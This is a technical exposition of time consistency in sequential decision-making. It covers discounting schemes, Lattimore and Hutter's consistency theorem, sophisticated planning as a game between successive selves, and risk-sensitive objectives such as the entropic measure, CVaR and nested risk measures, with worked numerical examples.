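Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Conversely, suppose the weights on two dates are in a different proportion later than they were at the start. Then the agent will reverse its ranking of some pair of rewards, one on each date. For the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2, day 30 counts 1.029 times as much as day 31 when seen from day 0, and 1.2 times as much when seen from day 30. If this agent can have either $100 on day 30 or a sum between $102.86 and $120 on day 31, it will plan on day 0 to wait for the larger sum, but on day 30 it will take the $100. A consistent agent must therefore keep the weights on every pair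 of dates in the same proportion. Since the pairs overlap, all its later weights must be the same constant multiple of the original ones.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. With re-anchored discounting, the weight depends only on the delay, so steps 1, 2 and 3 have weights d(1), d(2) and d(3) when seen from step 0, and d(0), d(1) and d(2) when seen from step 1. The theorem requires d(n) = α·d(n + 1) for every n, so each further step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, 1/α. If we call that number γ and set d(0) = 1, then d(n) = γ^n.

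The condition is easy to check for particular rules:

| Rule | Weights on steps 2, 3, 4 seen from step 0 | Seen from step 2 | Later weight ÷ earlier weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 1, 0.90, 0.81 | 1.23 for all three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, re-anchored | 0.71, 0.63, 0.56 | 1, 0.83, 0.71 | 1.40, 1.33, 1.29 |
| Fixed lifetime, steps 0 to 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 wherever the weight is positive |
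| Horizon of four steps that moves with the agent | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | No constant works, since step 4 goes from 0 to 1 |

An agent that fails the condition changes its plan in some environments and may keep it in others. The theorem also assumes that the agent ranks plans by the ordinary average of their weighted totals. Some attitudes to risk cause reversals even when the weights are exponential.

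An agent can use any discount weights without changing its plan, as long as each weight stays tied to a fixed calendar date. Exponential discounting is special only because the agent can restart the weights from the present at every step and still make the same choices.

### A fixed end and a moving horizon

The last two rows of the table start with identical weights. An agent with a fixed lifetime counts every reward before a set date in full and ignores all later ones. Because the date doesn't move, the remaining steps keep their weights as time passes. A moving horizon advances one step each time the agent does, so the agent may give full weight to a reward it ignored one step earlier.

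Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that keeps changing its plan and never earns any reward. At each step the agent can take an offer and receive no further rewards, or wait for the next offer. The first offer is 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. The agent values rewards in the current step and the next step equally, and ignores later ones. At the first step it plans to wait and take the 2/3. At the second step it can get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again. The next offer is always slightly larger, so the agent waits forever.

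At the start, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the first four offers at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583. It plans to take the third and does so two steps later. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits for the tenth offer, 10/11, and takes it because it gives no weight to the eleventh. The re-anchored hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 also avoids the trap. It plans to take the second offer, whose discounted value of 0.667/1.2 = 0.556 is the highest, and at the second step it still prefers 0.667 to a discounted 0.625. Its discount function is inconsistent, but the agent doesn't change its plan in this environment.

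Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare in such programs, presumably because few games keep offering something slightly better one move further on. For theoretical work, a fixed lifetime is the safer choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses one when extending two theories of rational choice to agents that act repeatedly. The fixed lifetime and a recursive calculation of values together make these agents time-consistent. But the designer has to know in advance when the agent's life will end, and can't study its behavior in the very long run.

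### What a small inconsistency costs

Computers round numbers, so even an agent with exponential weights will satisfy the theorem only approximately. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the harm is limited. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure the agent's loss by its original weights, as the value of its best plan at step 0 minus the value of what it actually does when it re-plans at every step. Then

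$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon+D_{0,t}+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}D_{k,k+1},\qquad D_{j,k}=\sum_{i\ge\max(j,k)}\left|d^j_i-d^k_i\right|$$

D measures how much two sets of weights differ on the steps they both cover. Step t is the first step after which at most ε of the original plan's value is still to come. Rescaling a whole set of weights changes no choice, so the designer can put the later weights on the same scale as the original ones before comparing them.

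Suppose rounding makes each of these distances at most one millionth. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 is worth at most 0.0043, so the agent loses at most about 0.005 in total, compared with the 100 that a reward of 1 at every step would be worth.

A long moving horizon is nearly harmless for the same reason. If an agent with γ = 0.9 looks only 50 steps ahead, one new reward comes into view at each step, but 0.9⁵⁰ is only 0.005, so the new reward hardly affects the plan. The agent loses at most 0.10, while the most it could earn is about 10. The agent that looks two steps ahead has no similarly small bound on its loss, because its weights change by a full unit at every step.

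A further example from Lattimore and Hutter shows that the bound is close to the best possible. An agent ignores the current step's reward and gives a small weight δ to every later reward up to some date. At the start, it plans to wait one step and then collect a reward of almost 1 at every step. But when it is time to start collecting, waiting another step forfeits only the current reward, which the agent ignores, and makes the later rewards slightly larger. The agent keeps putting off the start and finally collects one reward instead of a long series. Its weights at any two ages differ by a distance of only δ, yet it loses nearly everything, because δ is also the full weight of a single reward. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the total value at stake.

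### Uncertain termination risk

Hyperbolic weights can also meet the condition. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the hazard reading of discounting. A known and constant hazard rate λ, which is the risk per unit of time, leaves a chance of e^(−λt) that the reward survives to time t, and so leads to exponential discounting. If the agent doesn't know λ and its beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, it has to average the survival chances over all the possible rates:

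$$S(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The chance of surviving 30 days is 0.0025 if the risk is known to be 0.2 per day, but 1/7, or about 0.14, if the risk is unknown with the same mean. Nearly all of the difference comes from the possibility that the true risk is much lower than 0.2, since only a low risk leaves much chance of surviving that long.

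An agent that reaches day s has learned something about λ. By the ordinary rules of probability, its chance of surviving to day t is now

$$\frac{S(t)}{S(s)}=\frac{1+ks}{1+kt}$$

On any given day s, the numerator, 1 + ks, is the same for every future date. The new weights are therefore the original weights 1/(1 + kt) multiplied by a constant, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for consistency. Hyperbolic weights that stay anchored to a fixed start are consistent, which is why an agent that updates on its own survival still waits for the $110 on day 30.

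Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists use the term "hyperbolic discounting" for two things. Sozou compared separate decisions, such as a choice between today and tomorrow and a choice between day 30 and day 31, and an agent with an unknown hazard rate is more patient in the second. But an unknown hazard rate can't explain human preference reversals, in which people change their minds about a single decision as time passes. In February, for example, many people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they put it off.

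Dasgupta and Maskin go further and claim that the model predicts the opposite, with people becoming more determined to do the task early, since surviving until April lowers their estimate of the hazard. The formula doesn't support this. The agent's estimate does fall, from 0.2 per day at the start to 0.029 on day 30 in the example with k = 0.2. But its February comparison of the two April dates already allowed for this fall, because the choice only matters if the agent survives until April. The relative weight of the two dates therefore stays constant, and so does the strength of the preference.

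Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. An agent can wait for a reward of 100 due on day 10 or a reward of 125 due on day 20, and can switch between them later. Each reward has a 4 per cent chance of arriving early on any day before its due date, and the hazard rate is known to be 5 per cent per day. At the start, the larger reward is worth 72.4 and the smaller one 67.9, partly because the larger one has more days on which it might arrive early. If neither has arrived just before day 10, the smaller is worth 100 and the larger only 90.9, so the agent switches. It has learned that neither reward came early, and it gains by switching. The agent could have included this apparent reversal in its plan at the start.

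The consistent version of hyperbolic discounting has two practical drawbacks. First, the agent needs to know how long it has been running, since the same situation can call for different actions early and late. Skalse and Abate prove that in some tasks no rule based on the current state alone is optimal for a precommitted agent with non-exponential weights. Second, values can be infinite in endless tasks, depending on what the agent believes about the hazard rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* considers a wider family of these beliefs, which gives survival chances of (1 + t/β)^(−α). A bounded reward stream has a finite value when α is above 1, but it can have an infinite value under the simple hyperbola, where α = 1.

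### Planning as a game between successive selves

Everitt and colleagues attribute time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. A sophisticated agent predicts them correctly, though its later selves still want something different from what it wants now. Strotz described two ways to deal with this conflict. The agent can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

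Lattimore and Hutter treat the second strategy as a game with one player per step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. In their example, the player at step 1 gives weights 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the player at step 2 gives weights 3 and 1 to those at steps 2 and 3.

| Path | Rewards | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
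|---|---|---|---|
| Down at step 1 | 4 | 8 | no choice to make |
| Right, then down | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Right, then right | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Player 1 values the last path most, at 9. But if player 1 goes right, player 2 will go down, and player 1 will get 5. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the final choice, so it goes down at once and gets 8. A naive agent goes right in the hope of 9 and gets 5, while a precommitted agent gets the 9.

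Game theorists call the sophisticated agent's policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every step and after every possible history, no player can do better by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. If the game has a last step, reasoning backward from it finds such a policy. For games without one, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the expected value of rewards in the far future shrinks to zero. They cut off all rewards after some date, find an equilibrium of the shortened game, and repeat this with ever later dates. Some sequence of these equilibria converges, step by step, to a single policy, which is an equilibrium of the full game.

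Strotz argued that a sophisticated person in his continuous model would behave like an exponential discounter whose rate matches the present slope of their true discount function. That would make sophisticated planning easy to compute, but it doesn't hold for agents that choose step by step. Suppose the reward of 3 on the middle path falls to 1. Player 2 now gets 3 from going down and 6 from going right, so it goes right, and player 1 can safely go right too and get its 9. The agent has changed its choice because a path it was never going to take became worse. Apart from ties, an agent that maximizes one weighted sum of rewards never does this, whatever the weights, because making a rejected option worse can't turn another rejected option into the best one. Lattimore and Hutter use the two versions of the example together to prove that no single set of weights reproduces the sophisticated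 agent's behavior in general.

A game may also have several equilibria. For example, there are two for the agent that looks two steps ahead and receives offers of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If the next player is going to accept, the current player prefers to wait, because the next offer is larger and still within its horizon. If the next player is going to wait, the current player accepts, because any later reward counts for nothing. Players who accept must therefore alternate with players who wait. The agent earns 1/2 if the players at odd steps accept and 2/3 if those at even steps do, and both are much better than waiting for ever.

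Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player, because it moves first, could pick the equilibrium it prefers and take the agent to 2/3. That works here, but they acknowledge that surprisingly little research has studied how the players should settle on an equilibrium. They see this difficulty as another reason to use consistent weights.

The same problem arises in tasks that always end. Skalse and Abate construct one with two sophisticated policies that have different values. An agent that mixes them half and half isn't sophisticated, because its earlier choices depended on knowing how it would later break a tie. Skalse and Abate get a unique policy by requiring the agent to choose with equal probability among the actions it ranks equal best. This rule gives researchers a standard policy, but the agent's own preferences don't require it.

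### Discount factors that change with age

An agent that discounts exponentially at every moment can still be inconsistent if its discount factor changes over time. Gan, Hennes and colleagues give an example in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, with a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 the agent uses a factor of 0.95, so it values the rewards at 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 it uses a factor of 0.75, so it values them at 56.3 and 46.4 and prefers the 100. The weight of step 4 relative to step 3 has fallen from 0.95 to 0.75, which violates the condition in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

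The re-anchored hyperbolic agent changes its plan because its curve, which is the same every day, discounts near steps more steeply than far ones. Gan and colleagues' agent discounts every step within a plan at the same rate, but changes its plan when it switches to another curve. They compare it to a person who grows more patient with age and foresees the change. Growing more patient also breaks the condition, though the agent then moves towards the later reward.

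Gan and colleagues also look for equilibrium policies, which can differ from what an agent with any constant discount factor would do. In one example, the agent's factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on. With a constant 0.1 it would stay in its starting state, and with a constant 0.8 it would move to a second state. In equilibrium it moves to a third state, where it gets a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step. At the first step the agent is impatient and would prefer to stay, but if it did, its more patient later self would move to the second state, which gives no reward at that step.

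Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof gives no procedure for finding an equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give one for cases where the discount factor approaches a limit. Any finite environment has only a few critical discount factors at which two genuinely different policies tie for best. If the limit isn't one of them, from some step T onwards every player's factor is close enough to the limit that the same policy is best for all of them. The procedure fixes that policy from step T onwards, then works backwards to step 0, calculating each player's best action given what later players will do.

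The amount of computation grows with the square of T, and T can be huge. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and zero afterwards. If the factor stays constant forever, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

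The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, in which a time-consistent agent with a constant discount factor plans up to a fixed deadline. Both problems are hard because a description can state a very distant date in a few digits, not really because of inconsistency. Adding one binary digit to T doubles the number of steps the agent may have to work through. If the length of the description grows in proportion to T, the hardness result no longer applies.

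An approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some small ε by acting differently, is easier to find. One exists whenever the discount factor converges, even if the limit is one of the critical values. If the limit is also known to lie a certain distance below 1, the computing time depends mainly on how soon the factor comes close to its limit and stays there. An agent whose discount factor settles within a few hundred steps can therefore plan around its later selves with modest computation, as long as it knows in advance how the factor will change.

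## Which attitudes to risk make an agent change its plan

Lattimore and Hutter's condition for keeping a plan applies to agents that rank plans by the ordinary average of their discounted totals. An agent that discounts exponentially with a constant γ can still abandon its plans if it is risk-averse about those totals.

### Risk aversion about a discounted total

Write G for the discounted total of an agent's rewards. A common way to make the agent risk-averse is to replace the average of G with the entropic measure:

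$$\rho_\beta(G)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

The parameter β sets the degree of risk aversion. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that for small β the measure is close to the average of G minus β/2 times the variance of G. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the average. The measure is also the certainty equivalent of an agent with an exponential utility function, so an agent that maximises it still follows expected utility theory.

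Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and four steps from now the agent will choose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. The table shows how the agent scores each option if, at every step, it measures delay from that step and applies the same β.

| Steps until the choice | Score of the sure 2 | Score of the gamble | Sure payment at the time of choice that is as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
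| 4 | 0.125 | 0.264 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.441 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.614 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.686 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.693 | 0.69 |

At the start the gamble scores 0.264 and the sure 2 scores 0.125, so the agent plans to take the gamble. One step before the choice the ranking has reversed, and when the time comes the agent takes the sure 2.

The reason is that the entropic measure tolerates small gambles better than large ones, and discounting makes a distant gamble small. From four steps away the 10 counts as only 0.625, and the agent treats a gamble over so little almost neutrally. The algebra for a payoff X that is t steps away is

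$$\rho_\beta(\gamma^tX)=\gamma^t\,\rho_{\beta\gamma^t}(X)$$

The agent discounts the gamble's certainty equivalent exponentially, as one would expect, but it calculates that certainty equivalent with βγ^t instead of β.

An agent that keeps its original objective still uses βγ^t when it reaches step t. In the example, its effective parameter at the choice is 0.0625, so it values the gamble at 4.23 and takes it as planned. But it is less averse to risks that come later. With γ = 0.99, the effective parameter halves every 69 steps and falls to about a thousandth of its initial value after 690. A designer who adds β to make the agent avoid disasters therefore gets an agent that weighs distant disasters almost entirely by their expected loss.

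Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example, from a 1976 paper by Stratton Jaquette, in which this fading changes what the agent does. At every second step, the agent picks one of two gambles. In present value at the time of choice, the risky one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. The averages are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral agent always picks the risky gamble. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the best plan is to pick the safer gamble once and the risky one from then on. If the agent replans with β = 1 at each choice, it picks the safer gamble every time, while always planning to switch to the risky one next time.

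*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an agent with a fixed entropic objective can always act optimally by eventually following a single unchanging rule. For any discount factor, one such rule is optimal across a range of risk parameters next to zero. The agent's effective risk parameter shrinks at every step, so it eventually enters this range. Because the range includes zero, the rule is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent.

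The reversal can also occur with a discount factor well above 0.5. In *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, Osogami (2012) uses a yearly factor of 0.92 and a choice between two possible bills: $1,000 in one year with probability 0.3, or $2,000 in two years with probability 0.1. With β = 0.001, the agent at first prefers the larger, later bill, which it scores as equivalent to a cost of $367, against $373 for the smaller one. Just before the first year ends, with no news about either bill, it scores the larger bill at $425 and the smaller at $415, so it now prefers the smaller one.

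### What happens when an agent restarts its count

An agent that recalculates from scratch at every step restores the remaining rewards to their full size and drops the rewards it has already received. A risk-neutral agent still ranks its plans the same way, because neither change affects which plan has the higher average.

Dropping past rewards from the total doesn't change the plan of an agent with exponential utility, but changing the size of the rewards can. The reverse is true for square-root utility. Suppose an agent with square-root utility and no discounting expects to have 100 when it chooses between a sure 3 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it counts the 100, the gamble is as good as a sure 4.94, so it plans to take the gamble. If it restarts its count at zero when it makes the choice, the gamble is worth only 2.5, so it takes the 3. Only linear utility keeps the plan the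 same under both changes for every gamble, which is why risk neutrality belongs in the baseline.

Discounting is also no longer equivalent to a risk of termination when an agent is risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent values a reward shrunk to γ^t of its size the same as the full reward received with probability γ^t. Huang, Delage and Wang (2025), in *The role of mixed discounting in risk-averse sequential decision-making*, point out that the two values differ whenever utility is curved.

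If the agent faces the same choice between 2 and the gamble, but has a 50 per cent chance of termination at each step and applies β = 1 to whatever it actually collects, then from four steps away the sure 2 scores 0.056 and the gamble 0.032. The agent plans to take the sure 2 and does so if it survives. The chance of surviving to the choice is the same for both options, so it doesn't change their ranking. A risk-averse agent can therefore give exponentially less weight to later rewards and still keep its plans, if the lower weight comes from a real and constant hazard. The reversal occurs when discounting shrinks the rewards before the curved utility function is applied to them.

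Huang and colleagues reanalysed data from 32 risk-averse participants in a field experiment. For 10 of them, a statistical test rejected pure discounting in favour of a model that mixes discounting with a risk of interruption.

Another possible fix is to apply the curved utility function to each step's reward separately, then discount and add. This agent keeps its plans, since each step's utility takes the place of the reward in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. But Osogami shows that it cannot capture some cautious preferences. Suppose the agent can either pay $1,000 today or accept a 4.75 per cent chance, on each of 20 days, of having to pay $1,000. The second option costs $950 on average, but it could cost $20,000. Many cautious people would pay the $1,000. No agent that scores each day separately can agree with them, whatever its utility function, because the expected disutility of the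 second option is only 0.95 times that of a single sure payment, and discounting lowers it further.

### Judging a plan by its worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Smaller values of α make the agent more cautious. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. Doubling every payoff doubles the CVaR, and adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the CVaR, so neither change alters how the agent ranks its options. An agent that maximizes CVaR can still reverse its plan, even if it doesn't discount the future.

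Suppose an agent ranks options by the average of their worst 60 per cent of outcomes. A fair coin pays nothing on tails. On heads, the agent chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. Before the toss, the worst 60 per cent consists of the 50 per cent chance of tails plus the worst 10 per cent from heads. The average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 3)/0.6 = 0.50 if the agent plans to take the sure 3 and (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 0.17 if it plans to gamble, so it plans to take the 3. After heads, the worst 60 per cent of the gamble contains all of the 1s and half of the 10s. Its average is now (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10)/0.6 = 7, which is more than the sure 3, so the agent changes its plan and gambles.

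Learning that the coin landed heads doesn't justify the change, because the agent's plan already specified what to do after heads. An expected-utility agent with a fixed utility function would follow the plan. It multiplies everything on the heads side by one half before the toss and by one after it, so the two options keep the same order. With CVaR, the tails outcome makes up most of the worst 60 per cent before the toss, so it affects how much of the heads side the agent considers.

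Learning the result made this agent bolder, but *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a case in which another agent becomes more timid. That agent judges a choice by the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. With probability 0.9 it gets 2. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and an option that gains 1 nine times in ten and loses 2 once in ten. Beforehand, the cases in which it has to choose are exactly the worst tenth, so it judges the option by its full average of 0.7 and plans to take it. If it then has to choose, it looks at the worst tenth of the option's own outcomes, a loss of 2, and takes the 0.

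### Remembering the running total

A precommitted agent can follow its original CVaR plan by adjusting α as it goes. In the coin example, α has to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 after heads, because heads accounts for 10 percentage points of the worst 60% of outcomes and has a probability of 50%, and 10/50 is 0.2. In Gagne and Dayan's example, α rises from 0.1 to 1. Their companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), explains that the right adjustment depends on the states and outcomes the agent has encountered so far.

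Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, reduce the problem to an ordinary decision process by adding information about past rewards to the state. The method relies on another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here η is a target, and the expectation is the average amount by which the total falls short of it. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average, which it can do without reversals. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) describes the resulting calculation as two nested problems, an inner one that finds the best policy for a given target and an outer one that finds the best target.

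In the coin example the best target is 3. The plan to take the sure 3 falls short by 3 half the time, so it scores 3 − 1.5/0.6 = 0.50, as before. After heads the agent still has 3 to collect. The sure 3 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent takes the sure 3 as planned. In general, the agent needs to know how much of the target remains. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) treats this amount as a budget that the agent observes along with its state, and deep-learning systems can take it as an extra input. With discounting, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz add a variable for the current discount weight, γ^t. An agent with the entropic measure needs only the discount weight, which tracks how much time has passed.

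The larger state makes the calculation harder, since the agent needs a rule for every possible budget in every situation. The agent can also behave oddly. Once it has reached its target, extra reward doesn't raise its score, so if future rewards can't be negative, it is indifferent between collecting more and doing nothing. Its choice after heads also depends on what would have happened on tails. If the coin had only a 10 per cent chance of tails, the plan to gamble would score 5.63 and the plan to take the 3 would score 2.5. Two agents with the same options after heads and no reward so far would therefore choose differently because their coins had different chances of tails, a risk that neither still faces.

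### Scoring risk one step at a time

The alternative is to build the agent's caution into every step. A nested risk measure scores the last step first, then treats that score as a payoff in the step before, and so on back to the start. Gagne and Dayan write it as

$$R_0+\rho_0\big(R_1+\rho_1(R_2+\cdots)\big)$$

where R_t is the reward at step t and each ρ_t is a risk measure applied to what the agent knows at that point. In the coin example, the agent sees that it will prefer the gamble after heads, by 7 to 3. Before the toss it then compares an even chance of 0 or 7, which scores 1.17, with an even chance of 0 or 3, which scores 0.50. It prefers the gamble both before and after the toss, and has no plan to abandon.

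Making the agent consistent has changed its objective. The worst 60 per cent of outcomes under the plan to gamble still average 0.17. The score of 1.17 is the average of the worst 60 per cent of a set of scores, one of which is itself such an average, so it is hard to say what the score measures about the original outcomes. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) counts this as a drawback of nested measures in general.

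Nesting can also make an agent far too cautious, because its pessimism compounds. Suppose it loses 5 only if three events happen in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance, so the probability of the loss is one in a thousand. An agent that applies CVaR with α = 0.1 to the total scores the gamble at −0.05. An agent that applies the same measure at each step treats each event as certain and scores the gamble at −5. Gagne and Dayan built a similar task, in which the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

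The score also depends on when the agent receives information. Osogami considers a journey that takes 10 minutes in normal traffic (probability 0.9) and between 20 and 80 minutes otherwise. The worst half of all possible journeys averages 18 minutes. If the traveller will learn the state of the traffic before setting out, and applies the measure once to the traffic and once to the journey, the score rises to 21 minutes. The possible travel times and their probabilities are the same in both cases. Similarly, a designer who divides a task into shorter time steps may change how cautious a nested agent is without changing α.

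Nesting the entropic measure applies the full β at every step, so the agent's risk aversion doesn't fade. In Jaquette's example, the nested agent plans to pick the safer gamble every time and does so. It acts the same way as the agent that restarts its count but, unlike that agent, correctly predicts what it will do.

Time consistency is a weak test of whether a nested measure is good. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a given policy that no other policy beats everywhere, and constructs a series of nested measures that make it time-consistent. A designer can therefore find such measures for a wide variety of policies, including some whose attitude to risk nobody would choose.

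### Measures that need no repair

The entropic measure gives the same score whether the agent applies it once to the total or step by step, but only when there is no discounting. CVaR works with discounting, but applying it step by step can give a different score from applying it once to the total. *Dynamic risk measures*, a 2010 survey, reports a theorem that the entropic measure with a constant β is the only time-consistent measure among those that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, favour diversification and respond to every possible loss.

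Even fewer risk measures work when the agent discounts the future. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that don't know exactly how their environment behaves and apply a risk measure to this uncertainty. For such an agent to calculate its best policy by the usual backward updates, with one value per state, the measure must scale with the payoffs, which rules out the entropic measure, and must add up over independent risks, which rules out CVaR. Among measures that depend only on the probabilities of different payoffs and never score a better result lower, only the average, the worst case and the best case meet both conditions.

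The average belongs on this list only if the environment's unknown probabilities change independently at every step. If they are unknown but fixed, the agent can learn about them, and one value per state isn't enough. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, an agent earns 1 per step until termination, and its chance of surviving each step is fixed but equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, its expected discounted total is 1.386. If one value per state were enough, a backward update that averages over the unknown chance would leave this total unchanged, but the update lowers it to 1.347. As with the unknown hazard rate, the agent needs to remember how long it has survived. It hasn't reversed a preference, because it has only one policy to choose from.

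### Whether discounting requires risk neutrality

Risk aversion and exponential discounting fit together badly, and Matthew Sobel claimed that discounting itself requires risk neutrality. He imposes four axioms on preferences over random streams of rewards. Under the three familiar ones, the agent can rank all streams, its ranking has no sudden jumps, and it isn't indifferent between all of them. Under the fourth, decomposition, X is at least as good as Y if the difference X − Y is at least as good as receiving nothing. Together the axioms imply that the agent compares streams by their present values, with a unique set of discount factors. If the agent also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a straight line.

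The argument for risk neutrality depends heavily on decomposition, which requires the agent to judge a change without regard to what it already has. Risk-averse agents don't do this. For example, an agent that uses the entropic measure with β = 0.01 would accept a bet on a fair coin that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails, because the bet by itself is worth 0.40. But suppose the agent already holds a claim, worth 38.0, that pays 100 if the same coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Adding the bet lowers the total value to 33.4, because the bet pays out when the agent is already rich and loses money when it is poor. Conversely, an insurance contract is bad on average but good for someone exposed to the loss. Anyone who thinks it rational to buy insurance therefore has a reason to reject the axioms that lead to risk neutrality.

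Writing with James Alexander, Sobel (2024) later showed that the four axioms allow some other attitudes to risk. They imply a utility function made up of a linear function and a second function that never changes direction but may be flat in places. Utility can be taken as linear only if the reverse of decomposition also holds, so that whenever X is at least as good as Y, the difference X − Y is at least as good as nothing. Without this extra axiom, an agent that discounts the future need not be risk-neutral.

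The agent has little room to depart from risk neutrality, however. If the linear part is the expected present value, the agent might be indifferent between all streams above some threshold, but it will never strictly prefer a stream with a lower expected present value, so it still won't pay extra for insurance. How restrictive this is also depends on what the streams contain. Risk neutrality is a strong demand if they contain money, but if they contain utilities, it is just expected utility theory, and the agent can be as cautious about money as its utility function allows.

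### The price of separating risk from smoothing

Economists have another reason to want more flexible risk attitudes. When an agent adds up discounted utilities, the bend in the utility function determines both how much it dislikes gambles and how much it dislikes uneven rewards over time. David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed in 1978 how to separate the two, and Epstein and Zin extended the approach to endless horizons. In the version that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, the value of a stream of consumption c is

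$$V_t=\left[(1-\gamma)\,c_t^{\,1-1/\psi}+\gamma\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\alpha}\big]\Big)^{\frac{1-1/\psi}{1-\alpha}}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-1/\psi}}$$

As before, α measures risk aversion and 1/ψ measures the wish to smooth consumption over time. The agent converts the uncertain value of the next step into a certainty equivalent and combines it with today's consumption. Because the next step's value is calculated in the same way, the agent keeps its plans.

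Like Osogami's traveller, the agent also cares when it learns the outcome of a gamble. Suppose α = 2, 1/ψ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. The agent will consume 100 at step 1. A coin toss determines whether it consumes 400 or 100 at step 2, the last step, where value equals consumption. If it learns the result at step 1, its prospects from then on are as good as a sure value of 138.5. If it learns the result only at step 2, they are as good as 128.2. It would give up more than 7 per cent of its consumption from step 1 onwards to learn the result early, although it can do nothing with the information. With α = 0.5, equal to 1/ψ, both values are 156.25, so the timing makes no difference.

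Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, argues that a rational agent shouldn't pay for information it can't use. He also requires risk stationarity, meaning that the agent should rank the same lotteries the same way today and in the future. An agent has pure time preference if it gives future utility less weight merely because it comes later. Traeger proves that an agent can't have this preference if it meets both requirements, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and is averse to risk beyond its wish for smooth consumption.

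The entropic measure shows why. To be indifferent to the timing of news, the agent has to apply the measure once to its discounted total, so its effective risk aversion at step t is βγ^t. To rank lotteries the same way at every step, it needs that risk aversion to stay constant. It can meet both conditions only if β = 0, so that it is risk neutral about the total, or γ = 1, so that it doesn't discount.

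Traeger finds each of these compromises in the engineering literature on risk-sensitive control. Early work by David Jacobson and Peter Whittle uses no discounting and satisfies all the axioms. Later versions that discount the total produce control rules that change strangely over time as βγ^t fades. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's nested version avoids this, but its agent will give something up to get useless information.

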